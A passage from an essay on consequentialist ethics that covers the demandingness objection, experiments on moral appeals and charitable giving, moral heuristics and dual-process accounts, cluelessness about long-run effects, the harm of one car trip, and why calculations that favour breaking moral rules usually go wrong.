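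He acknowledges the obvious reply, quoting St Paul, that utilitarians can say they know what is right but are too weak to do it. The reply seems sufficient, because a theory can be true even if everyone who believes it behaves badly. A doctor who smokes may still be right that smoking is dangerous. One commenter on the Econlib post pointed out that if a moral philosophy were valid only when its believers followed it consistently, nihilism would be more or less the only valid one.

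Caplan designed the argument from conscience to avoid this reply. His example is Bill Dickens, a friend of nearly 25 years who is a utilitarian or close to it. Dickens often does unpleasant things because he thinks he has a duty to, and Caplan has never seen him treat anyone badly. He gives generously to charity, but he also goes skiing in Colorado and attends a games convention. If he forgot to tip a waiter, he would try to make it up to that waiter instead of sending the money to Oxfam. Caplan says he would not believe Dickens if Dickens blamed weakness for not giving more. He thinks someone so conscientious would give up the convention if he really believed he owed the money to the poor, and infers that Dickens does not believe it.

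This moves too quickly from small duties to enormous ones. Someone who always returns borrowed books may still fail to run into a burning house, even if he is sure that he should. Dickens's record shows that he has enough willpower to meet the demands of ordinary morality, which are much smaller than those of utilitarianism. Another commenter objected that Caplan uses "morally exemplary" in the ordinary sense, when the argument works only if the people are exemplary by utilitarian standards. The same commenter thought that giving away half his income would be far easier than being as kind as Mr Rogers, the famously gentle children's television presenter. People who are sometimes unkind don't usually conclude that they never believed in kindness.

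But Caplan is right that weakness doesn't describe every case well. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will, and the typical example involves a struggle, as when a man who has sworn to stop smoking lights a cigarette. Dickens presumably books his skiing holiday calmly, months ahead. If he never feels torn about it, we may reasonably wonder whether he thinks he is doing anything wrong.

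Someone who accepts a demanding ideal may fall short of it because it isn't on his mind. *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* describes how people who care about animals can still eat them because they don't connect the meat with a living creature. Shops and advertisers make this easier by keeping heads, hair and blood out of sight. A man looking at ski passes likewise sees nothing to remind him of malaria. A commenter on Econlib described himself along these lines, as a utilitarian when he thinks about morality in the abstract and merely a decent person when he deals with what is in front of him.

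Like scalar consequentialists, Dickens may also believe that giving the money away would be better without believing it is wrong to keep it. In that case, he has no reason to feel guilty.

We can sometimes tell weakness from disbelief by asking what people would do if acting on their belief became easier. Suppose Dickens's employer offered to send half of every future pay rise directly to a malaria charity, so that he never saw the money. If he thinks he ought to give more but finds it hard, he has reason to welcome the offer. If he doesn't think so, he would only lose money he would rather keep. Regret is a less reliable sign, since people can easily claim to feel it. Gradidge and colleagues describe environmental researchers who valued eating less meat but said they lacked the willpower. They suggest that such explanations may be a way of easing discomfort, so claiming to be weak can be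 as convenient as denying that eating meat is wrong.

Caplan's argument adds little to the case against utilitarianism, even if he is right about what Dickens believes. It shows that a thoughtful and decent person feels free, in practice, to keep most of his money. The demandingness objection already rests on that intuition, and if Braddock is right that the intuition is poor evidence, it is no better evidence when a utilitarian has it.

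A passage from Joshua Greene's *Moral Tribes*, quoted by another commenter, offers utilitarians a way to live with the charge of hypocrisy. Greene imagines someone who tries to become a "happiness pump", giving up everything that could do more good elsewhere. Such a person would be miserable, and would soon either find an excuse to drop the philosophy or settle for being a hypocrite. They would then be back to deciding how much of a hypocrite to be. Greene concludes that real utilitarians should not attempt this, but should not give themselves "a free pass" either. The first dentist's $8,000 is one way to follow this advice, although Greene's argument doesn't show that she should stop at that figure.

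### Whether a belief without action is idle

If the first dentist said every year for thirty years that she ought to give $50,000, but gave nothing, we would start to wonder what her belief amounted to. Her belief would not help anyone with malaria. It might even do harm if admitting her fault made her feel honest enough to stop worrying about it.

A belief can affect what people do even if they never do what it most obviously requires. Suppose a man thinks factory farming is wrong but can't give up bacon. He might still vote for a law that forbids farmers to keep pigs in cramped stalls, knowing that it will make his bacon more expensive. Voting is easier for him because it takes ten minutes, while giving up bacon takes willpower every morning. If he had talked himself into believing that pigs don't suffer, he would have no reason to vote for the law. The commenter who called himself a utilitarian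 only in the abstract made a similar point, that people can build institutions to help them act better together than they manage to alone.

The dentist's belief could show in other ways, such as in what she teaches her children or how she responds when a colleague gives away half his salary. If it never shows, the objection is correct. She has gained at most a true opinion, and it is doubtful whether she really holds it.

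Good intentions also fade. Gradidge and colleagues describe a study in which people felt uncomfortable about eating meat and were willing to eat less of it. Within two weeks both the discomfort and the willingness had declined, because people had begun to excuse themselves by doubting the information or comparing eating meat with worse things. A to-do list won't prevent this by itself. The dentist would do better to set up a monthly payment and choose a date for increasing it, since the payment will continue even if she no longer feels moved by Singer's article.

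### How much to ask of other people

The standard people should privately accept may be different from the one they should ask others to meet. Suppose a charity can ask everyone in a country to give 50 per cent of their income or to give 10 per cent. If everyone earns the same, and people either give what the charity asks or give nothing, then:

share of total income raised = share requested × proportion who comply

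If 1 per cent of people would comply with a request to give 50 per cent of their income, it raises 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5 per cent of total income. If 20 per cent would comply with a request to give 10 per cent, it raises 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, which is four times as much. The higher request would need 4 per cent of people to comply to match the lower one.

These proportions are invented, and the answer depends on them. It also depends on what people do when they fall short. If the request for 50 per cent led another 30 per cent of the population to give 5 per cent of their income, it would raise a further 1.5 per cent, matching the total from a 10 per cent norm. A 10 per cent norm would also not necessarily make the most generous people give less. If 19 per cent of people gave a tenth and the most generous 1 per cent still gave half, the total would be 2.4 per cent.

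In a 2014 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a norm of giving 10 per cent of one's income to charity. He argued that nobody is perfect, and that people who aim at an impossible goal are liable to miss it and then do nothing, so it is better to set an arbitrary goal that many of them can reach. The organization Giving What We Can asks people to pledge the same share.

### Experiments on moral arguments and donations

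Kagan, Singer and other philosophers have worried that telling people they have a demanding duty to give might make them give less. Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022) tested this in two experiments in *Demanding the Morally Demanding*. In the first, 2,500 people recruited online each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. One group read about British parliamentary procedure. Another read a short argument about global poverty and what people in rich countries can do about it. Three more groups read the same argument plus a sentence saying, respectively, that they could do a lot of good by giving, that they should give, or that they were "morally obligated" to give.

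The argument alone raised the proportion of people who donated by 11 percentage points and the total amount by 51.7 per cent. None of the added sentences had a detectable effect on how many people gave. In the second experiment, 1,200 people saw either the unrelated text or a version of the argument on Giving What We Can's website, with or without the sentence about obligation. The argument raised the proportion donating by 12 percentage points and the amount by 42.9 per cent. The sentence about obligation again made no detectable difference.

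Grodeck and Schoenegger found little evidence that moral demands increase giving or that they backfire. The first experiment provided weak evidence that donors who read the strongest sentence gave smaller amounts, but the second did not replicate this. Their data suggest that moral demands are unlikely to greatly change how many people give, though an effect of several per cent in either direction is still possible.

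The stakes were only £1 and each participant made a single decision, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people would respond in the same way to a request for a month's salary, or would still be giving a year later. The extra sentence also followed a longer argument that may already have had most of the persuasive effect. And the experiments tested the effect of the language of duty more than the effect of a high standard, because the sentence told people that they had a duty to give without specifying how much. Someone could accept that duty and believe that giving 20 pence fulfilled it.

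Grodeck and Schoenegger came closer to testing a high standard when they asked participants how likely they were to ever take a Giving What We Can pledge. Some participants read that the pledge was for 1 per cent of income and others that it was for 10 per cent. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average answer was 2.47 for the smaller pledge and 2.0 for the larger one. Participants could also click on a link to learn more, and 34 of the 601 who read about the smaller pledge did so, compared with 21 of the 593 who read about the larger one. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

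People were more willing to consider the 1 per cent pledge, but the 10 per cent pledge might still raise more. If everyone who clicked went on to take the pledge, and all had the same income, the 1 per cent pledge would raise about 0.06 per cent of the group's income and the 10 per cent pledge about 0.35 per cent. To raise as much, the smaller pledge would have to attract ten times as many people, and it attracted fewer than twice as many clicks. Clicking on a link is much easier than giving away a tenth of one's income every year, so the true difference in money raised may be smaller. Still, the result suggests that we should not assume the easiest request always does the most good.

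Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, including Singer, tested his argument in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). They told American participants that they might win $100 and asked how much they would give to one of GiveWell's top-rated charities. Before answering, some participants read about the child in the pond, along with the suggestion that people care more about those nearby only because humans evolved in small groups. Others saw a picture of a girl in Chad whom a charity had helped. Two groups received both appeals, in different orders, and a control group received neither.

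| Appeal | Average pledge from $100 | Share who pledged something |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.66 | 80.6% |
| Argument | $41.83 | 83.8% |
| Picture | $45.51 | 86.5% |
| Argument, then picture | $47.40 | 83.4% |
| Picture, then argument | $43.94 | 86.7% |

These averages cover the 975 participants who passed checks on the quality of their answers. Lindauer and colleagues had expected the picture followed by the argument to work best, but it did no better than either appeal alone. The evidence that the argument worked is weaker than in Grodeck and Schoenegger's experiments. The argument's effect was statistically significant in a one-sided test for an increase, but the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. The difference between the argument and the picture was also small enough to be due to chance.

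People who read the argument did not report a noticeably stronger moral responsibility to help poor children than the control group did. Some of them may have given more without becoming more convinced that they had to. The argument also left out Singer's far more demanding conclusion, ending instead with a question suggesting that people should use "at least some of our extra money" to help. The experiment gives some support to the idea that his reasoning can raise money when it ends with a modest request, but it did not compare that request with the full demand.

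Someone who believes that morality requires giving half can honestly ask people for a tenth, as long as she doesn't tell them that a tenth is all they owe. Similarly, a doctor who advises an inactive patient to walk for 20 minutes a day isn't claiming that more exercise would do him no good. If the second dentist asks the first whether 10 per cent is enough, she can say that she gives 10 per cent herself but doesn't think it is enough.

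## How moral heuristics work and where they misfire

"Give a tenth of your income" is a moral heuristic. People who follow it don't have to compare every gift they could make, and rules against lying, stealing and breaking promises save effort in the same way. But people can keep following a rule where it does no good, and it may feel just as compelling there. If this happens often, some intuitions that seem to refute consequentialism may be side effects of useful habits.

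### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick describe the use of heuristics as attribute substitution. When people find it difficult to judge one thing (the target attribute), they judge something easier instead, often without noticing. For example, most people estimate that more words in four pages of a novel end in "ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter. This can't be true, because every word that ends in "ing" also has "n" in that position. But words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, and people treat that as a sign that there are more of them.

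In a 2005 paper, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that we make many moral judgements in this way. On his account, working out which act would be best is hard, so we ask an easier question, such as whether an act is a lie or a betrayal, or whether it would cause harm rather than allow it. The easier question usually leads to the right answer, since lies and betrayals usually make things worse. People make mistakes when they apply a rule, such as the one against lying, to a case where the usual reason for it is missing.

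Such mistakes can feel right even to people who recognize them. Sunstein describes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's reaction to a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gould knew this, but felt as if a little man in his head kept insisting that Linda couldn't be just a bank teller. Moral intuitions may persist in the same way.

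### Airbags, carmakers and vaccines

One of Sunstein's examples comes from an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003), who asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would kill them, for a total of 1.01 per cent. More than two thirds of participants chose the first car. They had not misunderstood the numbers, because people preferred a 1.01 per cent risk to a 2 per cent risk when none of the risk came from the airbag.

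Sunstein thinks these participants were following a rule to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. The rule makes sense for babysitters and security guards, but an airbag is only a device. He thinks people should choose it if it makes them safer overall.

Koehler and Gershoff were not convinced that the participants had made a mistake. They replied that an airbag that kills a driver does further damage, because the victim's family and friends may stop trusting carmakers and safety agencies and feel less safe. This is a fair point, but the second car prevents 100 deaths from impact for every death its airbag causes. The first car is therefore the better choice only if one airbag death is worse than 100 ordinary road deaths.

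Sunstein's next example is a carmaker that rejects a $100 million safety measure because it would save only four lives, which works out to $25 million per life, and the company's limit is $10 million. Experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi found that people punish companies for making such calculations, even when the companies place a high value on human life. People are more lenient with a company that exposes customers to a risk without estimating how many will die.

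Sunstein suggests that people are applying the rule "do not knowingly cause a death". A company that has done the calculation knows that people will die, whereas one that hasn't can speak only of a risk. He predicted that people would punish a company more if it knew that its product would kill ten of its ten million customers than if it knew that each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of dying, even though the expected number of deaths is ten either way. He had no data on this comparison, but the prediction fits Viscusi's results. A company that never asks how many people its cars will kill is hardly more caring than one that does, so indifference to human life would be a weak reason for jurors to give for punishing the second company more.

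People can also ignore what a punishment will achieve. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked participants, including a group of judges, to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would lead the company to make a safer product. In another, it would probably lead the company to stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most participants chose the same penalty in both versions.

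The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends jurors who ignore the wider effects of penalties. She points out that jurors decide only what a defendant deserves, while legislatures and agencies, which can gather the necessary information, deal with those effects. This may explain why jurors are used to ignoring them, but it is a weaker defence when experimenters have just told the jurors what the effects will be.

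Ritov and Baron had also studied vaccination, Sunstein's example of the distinction between acts and omissions. In a 1990 experiment, they asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. A vaccine with any death rate below 10 in 10,000 would make the child safer, but most answers were well below 9, and the reluctant participants would accept only about 5 on average. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 leaves the child with the higher risk of 10 in 10,000.

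Sunstein argues that harmful acts are usually worse than harmful omissions because people who do harm are more likely to intend it, and their victims are more likely to die. A murderer wants the victim dead and makes sure of it, while a bystander who fails to rescue someone may wish the victim no harm. Neither difference applies when a parent decides whether to vaccinate a child.

The psychologist Christopher Anderson agrees that people are biased towards omissions in some contexts, but warns that the cause is hard to isolate. Outside the laboratory, acting often also means changing the status quo, interfering with nature or causing harm more directly, and people may be reacting to any of these.

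The vaccine case matters to the argument about Joe's kidney because critics of consequentialism need the claim that harming is worse than failing to help. If that distinction is a heuristic, they cannot assume it is a basic moral truth. But the vaccine case does not show that the distinction is always a heuristic. Each child is at risk from both the flu and the vaccine, so vaccination improves every child's chances without sacrificing one child for another. The doctor in Transplant would kill one patient to save five others. A critic can therefore agree that parents should accept the vaccine and still hold that the doctor must not kill.

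### Whose standard makes it an error

We can check people's estimates of how many words end in "ing" by counting the words, but Sunstein has no such check for moral judgements, and his commentators pressed him on this. He had tried to avoid relying on a controversial theory such as utilitarianism, so he used what he called weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of laws are relevant, other things being equal, to what the law should be. A weak consequentialist can also care about rights, and may count rights violations among the bad consequences.

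Matthew Adler, a professor of law, objected that this standard is either too weak or too controversial. If it means only that consequences count for something, a juror can accept it and still punish the carmaker severely because he thinks respect for human life counts for more. His judgement is an error only if consequences are important enough to override such considerations, which is not true on many moral theories. Adler accepts this stronger claim but thinks Sunstein should have defended it openly.

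Barbara Fried, another legal scholar, asks how we can tell a misfiring heuristic from a moral principle that people hold for its own sake. When a child falls down a well, the public will spend millions on a rescue, but it may refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save 100 lives. This preference could come from a misfiring rule about saving lives. Or people may hold a separate principle that it is dehumanizing to stand by while someone they can see is dying.

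The psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright add that moral principles have the same form as heuristics. "Maximize utility" is also a short rule that ignores many details of a situation, and they think it also leads people astray. Sunstein had already pointed out that opponents of utilitarianism could call it a heuristic too.

In a reply, Sunstein maintained that we can recognize errors caused by moral heuristics without relying on a contentious moral view or controversial claims about moral truth. His claim is most convincing in the airbag case, because the participants were choosing for themselves and presumably wanted to survive. People who think wrongdoers should get what they deserve may not want to set penalties by their effects, so the claim is least convincing for punishment.

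David Pizarro and Eric Luis Uhlmann propose a test for errors in moral judgement that does not depend on which moral theory is correct. On their test, a judgement is an error if it depends on something that the person making it would consider irrelevant. For example, people often say that they punish to deter crime, but experiments show that they respond to how serious the crime was and largely ignore factors that affect deterrence. Presumably some of them would change their judgement if they noticed this.

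However, people may keep a judgement even after losing their reasons for it. Jonathan Haidt interviewed several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos, such as safe and consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. Some objected that a child might suffer, but he never saw any of them stop condemning the act when they realized there could be no child. They looked for another reason instead. So when people stand by an intuition, it may be a principle they hold for its own sake, or they may only be defending it.

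### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Sunstein is especially suspicious of intuitions about exotic cases, such as killing one innocent person to save twenty. He thinks the rule against killing innocent people is excellent for ordinary life, where people who believe a killing is necessary are often wrong. But when a case rules out such mistakes, he thinks our firm reaction to it may be weak evidence about what is right in that case.

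The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene developed a more general version of this idea. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for the kinds of picture the manufacturer planned for, but in unusual light a photographer may do better in manual mode. Greene thinks our automatic moral reactions are similarly reliable when evolution, our culture or our own experience has prepared us for a problem. When none of these has prepared us, it would take a kind of miracle for our reactions to be right, so he thinks we should rely more on deliberate reasoning.

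Greene's brain-imaging experiments, which Tedesco cited against intuitions, used two cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would switch it to another track, where it will kill one person, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues reported that areas of the brain associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge. On Greene's dual-process account, automatic emotional reactions tend to make us judge that we must not push, while slower reasoning tends to make us judge that we should save more people.

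In his 2005 article *Ethics and Intuitions*, Peter Singer used these findings to argue against relying on such intuitions. For most of human history, people could harm each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we evolved a strong reaction against doing that. Nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until about two centuries ago, so we have no comparable reaction to it. Singer thinks the age of a method of killing makes no moral difference, and concludes that we should not trust an intuition that depends on it.

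The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the neuroscience adds no support to this argument. Singer needs to show that people object to pushing because it is up close, and that being up close is morally irrelevant. A brain scan cannot show the second of these, so Singer has to rely on his own moral judgement. Once we accept that judgement, we can dismiss the intuition whichever part of the brain it comes from.

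Greene agrees that no moral conclusion follows from science alone, but he thinks experiments can reveal what we are responding to. If a study showed that jurors gave harsher sentences to black defendants, we would conclude that their judgements were unreliable. That conclusion depends on the moral premise that race is irrelevant, but it also depends on the study, because the jurors might sincerely deny that race had influenced them. This is a good answer to the claim that psychology is useless here, but it doesn't show that brain scans help. We need to know which features of a case change people's judgements, and experimenters can find that out by varying the cases and asking questions.

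Even then, the footbridge case is hard to interpret. John Mikhail, who studies law and moral psychology, argues that people distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Whoever pushes the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the other track dies as a side effect of saving the five. The laws of war make a similar distinction when they forbid attacks aimed at civilians but sometimes permit attacks that will foreseeably kill some. If people are responding to this distinction, Singer has to argue that it is irrelevant, which is much harder than arguing that it doesn't matter how old a method of killing is.

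Later research has supported some of Greene's findings and cast doubt on others. In a 2022 study of 45 countries, Bence Bago and colleagues found that people in every group of cultures were less willing to sacrifice someone when it required physical force, which supports Greene's view that people respond to the use of force. But the link between slow thinking and consequentialist answers looks weaker than it once did. In experiments by Bago and Wim De Neys (2019), participants first answered under time pressure while remembering a pattern, then answered again after thinking. Those who finally chose to sacrifice one person to save more had usually given the same answer at first.

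Guy Kahane and colleagues pointed out that the automatic answer to a moral question is sometimes the consequentialist one. If a small lie would spare someone serious harm, most people feel at once that they should tell it, and a person who refuses has to resist that feeling. In their brain-imaging study, brain activity depended more on whether an answer was intuitive than on whether it was consequentialist.

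So utilitarians can't claim that reasoning supports them while mere feeling supports their opponents. But Greene's advice about unfamiliar problems requires only that automatic reactions come from experience of some kind and may go wrong where that experience is lacking. His advice gives us some reason to distrust the feeling that we may ignore distant strangers, because for most of human history nobody could save a child thousands of miles away.

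The advice is harder to apply to Transplant. Killing one patient to save five others, with no risk of discovery, is a highly unfamiliar problem, but it also involves the familiar temptation to harm someone who trusts us. Greene's principle doesn't determine which description we should use. Reasoning can also fail on unfamiliar problems, because we have no record of which arguments lead to good results in such cases.

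### When a simple rule is more accurate

Sunstein and Greene allow that heuristics usually work. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further, arguing that a simple rule can beat a complicated method even if the complicated method takes no time or effort to use. He calls a rule's fit with its environment "ecological rationality", and thinks we should ask which environments a rule suits rather than whether it is rational in itself.

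One example is the recognition heuristic. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players predicts that the familiar one will win. This works fairly well because players who win a lot get into the newspapers. Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings tested the rule on matches at Wimbledon in 2003. Ranking the players by how many amateur players recognized them predicted 72 per cent of the results, slightly more than the official rankings did. The same rule would be useless for predicting which player has the older sister, because that has nothing to do with fame.

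It seems odd that ignoring information could improve a prediction. The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, explain it with a standard result from statistics:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Irreducible error comes from noise that no method can remove. Bias is a method's tendency to predict too high or too low on average, and variance is how much its predictions change when we fit it to a different sample. One example is a model that predicts how many miles a car will last. Adding the driver's weight may reduce the model's bias a little, but the model will also pick up accidental patterns in the sample, such as three heavy drivers who happened to own bad cars. This increases its variance and may make its predictions worse.

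With invented numbers, a simple rule and a complicated model might compare like this:

| | Irreducible error | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, small sample | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| Complicated model, small sample | 10 | 1 | 16 | 27 |
| Simple rule, sample eight times as large | 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 19.25 |
| Complicated model, sample eight times as large | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |

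The simple rule does better when data are scarce and worse when they are plentiful, so which method is better depends on where it is used. Thorstad gives a business example in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. Cisco, a technology company, would buy only companies with at most 75 employees, at least 75 per cent of them engineers. That may have been a good rule for Cisco, but it would be a bad one for a restaurant chain, which needs few engineers.

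Gigerenzer applies the same idea to moral behaviour. Many people follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it". This rule makes most people organ donors in countries where they have to opt out, but leaves most people off the register in countries where they have to opt in, though they may be just as generous. This is a reason to be cautious about defending moral rules on the grounds that they fit their environment, because this rule may suit the people who follow it without helping those who need an organ.

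### Choosing when long-run effects are unknown

Some consequentialists think almost everything depends on effects nobody can foresee. An ordinary act can influence who meets whom, which children are born and what they do, and its effects may continue as long as there are people. Thorstad and Mogensen consider the view that, in most cases, an act's effects on the distant future make up the vast majority of its expected value. They think this view raises two problems even for a decision as trivial as whether to get up early.

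One problem is decision paralysis. Someone who gets up early may get more work done, and the work might influence a student who later governs a country. But nobody knows whether this makes the distant future better or worse, or by how much. Philosophers call this cluelessness. If the distant future matters most and we are clueless about how our actions affect it, it is unclear how a rational person could choose at all.

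The other problem is that deliberation itself becomes too demanding. To compare the long-run effects of getting up and sleeping in, a person would have to consider so many possibilities that it would take her several years. People would have to give up most of their lives just to find out what is best, whereas the usual demandingness objection concerns how much they must give up once they know.

Thorstad and Mogensen argue that gathering more evidence before acting does not solve the problem, because it would make deliberation even more demanding and people are just as clueless about its long-run effects. They also argue that assigning precise probabilities does not help. If getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance, a person should sleep in, but nobody can tell such tiny probabilities apart.

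A consequentialist could use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but then she needs a rule for choosing when different probabilities make different acts best. If she may do any act that is best on at least one probability in the range, almost everything is permissible, even spending the day poisoning pigeons. Requiring an act to be best on every probability would rule out almost everything.

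Another answer is that the unknown effects cancel out. Helping an elderly woman across the road holds up traffic, which might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but is just as likely to prevent such a birth. Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and argues that we may ignore such effects because we have no more reason to expect one than the other. Thorstad and Mogensen reply that most decisions are not so evenly balanced. We have some reason to think that early rising makes people more productive and that productivity affects the future, but we don't know how to weigh these reasons against others, and they are very unlikely to balance exactly.

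Their own solution is to ask which decision procedure a person should use, rather than which act she should choose. They call the first a question of procedural rationality and the second a question of substantive rationality. Someone can make a rational choice by an irrational procedure. Frank, for example, buys the shares that his evidence favours, but he does so because mysterious voices tell him to.

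They think it is often fairly clear how to decide even when the best act is unknown. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-run effects. Someone with $500 should, if possible, let a larger organization decide, or else roughly compare a few options. Someone lying in bed should gather no evidence and decide quickly, considering only what will happen soon. The less that is at stake, the sooner the effort of deciding outweighs any improvement in the decision. Long-run models also need many untestable assumptions, so they may be less accurate than simple ones as well as harder to use.

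This largely solves the problem of having to deliberate too much. A consequentialist has no reason to demand years of thought about an alarm clock when more thought is unlikely to improve the choice. It is less clear whether this also solves the problem of paralysis.

In a forum post, *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, Anthony DiGiovanni questions whether rules that work well on a small scale should also work well over the very long run. He thinks our sense of which ways of deciding are effective is extremely unreliable when applied to the distant future. The statistical argument for simple rules is that a small sample can mislead a model with too many variables. He thinks this is beside the point, because his worry is that every model, simple or complicated, omits the possibilities that matter most because nobody has thought of them.

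The objection seems right about accuracy. We can test the recognition heuristic because each tennis match has a winner, but we have no record of how much good early risers do over ten thousand years. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves point out that nobody has observed such effects. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* also mentions research suggesting that humans' evolved heuristics may perform badly outside the conditions in which they evolved.

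Thorstad and Mogensen can still say that people have limited minds and limited time, and that it is reasonable to stop thinking when more thought won't help. But this only justifies deciding quickly, not deciding by short-term effects rather than by tossing a coin. If short-term effects are a tiny part of what matters, they are a good guide only if the unknown effects don't tend to favour the other option. That is close to the claim that unknown effects cancel out, which Thorstad and Mogensen reject. They could reply that any sensible account must allow us to go to work instead of poisoning pigeons. Most people would agree, but Thorstad and Mogensen would then be relying on an intuition about how to decide, without having shown that deciding this way leads to better results.

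### Whether to take one car trip

The same difficulty arises when the effects are less remote but each person's contribution is tiny. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that nobody has a moral obligation to avoid a drive just for fun, since global warming will happen whether or not they take it. The philosopher Avram Hiller disagrees, and proposes a way to estimate the harm:

harm of one trip = (emissions from the trip ÷ all emissions causing climate change) × total harm from climate change

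Suppose a 100-kilometre drive emits 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the emissions responsible for climate change total 4 trillion tonnes. The drive's share is 5 parts in a million billion. If humanity will lose 2 billion years of healthy life to climate change, or about 17.5 trillion hours, the drive's share of the harm is about five minutes of healthy life. If the total harm is ten times greater, the drive's share is nearly an hour. Hiller estimates that a Sunday drive has the expected effect of spoiling someone's afternoon.

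Gesang (2020), in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, doubts that anyone can do this calculation properly. The figure for the trip leaves out the emissions from making the car, and he thinks nobody can estimate the total harm, which depends on things like how fast China's economy grows. The formula also divides the total harm equally among all emissions, whereas a consequentialist wants to know what difference this particular trip makes.

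Kagan answers the last point. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that farmers raise one more. A car trip might similarly have a tiny chance of pushing the climate past a threshold. Gesang replies that markets don't always respond this way, partly because subsidies protect farmers from changes in demand. He also thinks the low probability of crossing a climate threshold almost offsets the size of the harm.

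Even a tiny chance of harm can matter if the harm is large enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance of spoiling a trillion afternoons has an expected harm of one spoiled afternoon, which matters if the driver gains only a little pleasure. So Gesang gives good reasons to doubt Hiller's estimate, but no reason to think the true figure is zero.

Gesang proposes a "great event heuristic" because people are much better at judging large differences than small ones. We can see whether a football stadium holds 800 people or 5,000, but not whether it holds 780 or 881. If a rough estimate suggests that the options would do similar amounts of good, he thinks we should look for another that would do far more, rather than spend time on a more exact comparison. He compares boycotting an oil company, which might cost someone an extra €30 for petrol, with giving the €30 to a charity that can restore a blind person's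 sight. Nobody knows whether one person's boycott achieves anything, but the donation is clearly better.

This is useful advice for someone deciding how to use €30. But it doesn't settle whether the driver should take the trip, because she can stay at home and still donate, and even add the petrol money she saves. The heuristic applies only when the options compete for the same money, time or willpower. Gesang could reply that willpower is limited, and that someone who feels she has done her share by staying at home may give less.

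Joint efforts may also fail if everyone follows the rule. Gesang admits that a boycott would fail if many people reasoned as he does, and that publishing the advice makes this more likely. He thinks the result could still be better overall if everyone put their effort into something more effective. He also makes an exception for contributions that require almost no sacrifice, such as voting, partly because his rough estimates might be wrong. The driver could use this exception on days when she doesn't much care whether she goes out.

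The great event heuristic makes deliberation easier without making morality less demanding. Someone who follows it no longer has to worry about the exact harm of each journey, but after she has given €30 to restore one person's sight, her best option will probably be to give another €30.

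## Why a calculation in favour of breaking a moral rule is usually wrong

Moral rules sometimes give the wrong result, but so do the calculations people make when they consider breaking one. Suppose a fundraiser for a malaria charity knows that it costs about $5,000 to save a life. If she tells donors that it costs $500, they will give an extra $200,000 this year, enough to save 40 people. She can't think of anyone the lie would seriously hurt, so she concludes that she ought to tell it.

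Her calculation leaves out what the charity would lose if donors discovered the lie. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, and the charity would then lose $1 million a year for five years, the expected loss is 0.2 × $5 million, or $1 million, which is five times what the lie would raise.

Richard Chappell calls acting on a first rough calculation "naive utilitarianism". He compares someone who does this to an archer who ignores the wind, aims straight at the target and misses. A better archer aims to one side so that the wind carries the arrow to the target. A prudent utilitarian likewise seeks the best outcome but allows for her own errors, usually by keeping rules that have proved reliable.

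The fundraiser might answer that she can add the risk of exposure to her calculation. If she puts it at 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the lie looks worthwhile again. A prudent utilitarian therefore needs reasons to distrust the improved calculation too.

### Mackie's six reasons

In 1985 the philosopher J. L. Mackie listed six reasons why utilitarians should not decide what to do by calculating case by case:

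1. People usually lack the time and energy.
2. Even when they have the time, they usually lack the information.
3. Their own interests and affections distort their judgement.
4. Even if they work out the right choice, they may be too weak-willed to carry it out.
5. Other people may treat a justified exception as a precedent for wrong acts that resemble it.
6. A morality that people can live by must not set standards so high that nobody comes near them.

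Not all of these reasons count against the fundraiser's lie. She may have months to plan her campaign, so lack of time is no obstacle, and the sixth supports asking people for less generosity rather than forbidding them to lie. But she doesn't know who will check her figures, and she badly wants her charity to succeed. If a fundraiser elsewhere hears that she got away with it, he may tell the same lie for a programme that doesn't work.

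### Moore's case for never breaking a useful rule

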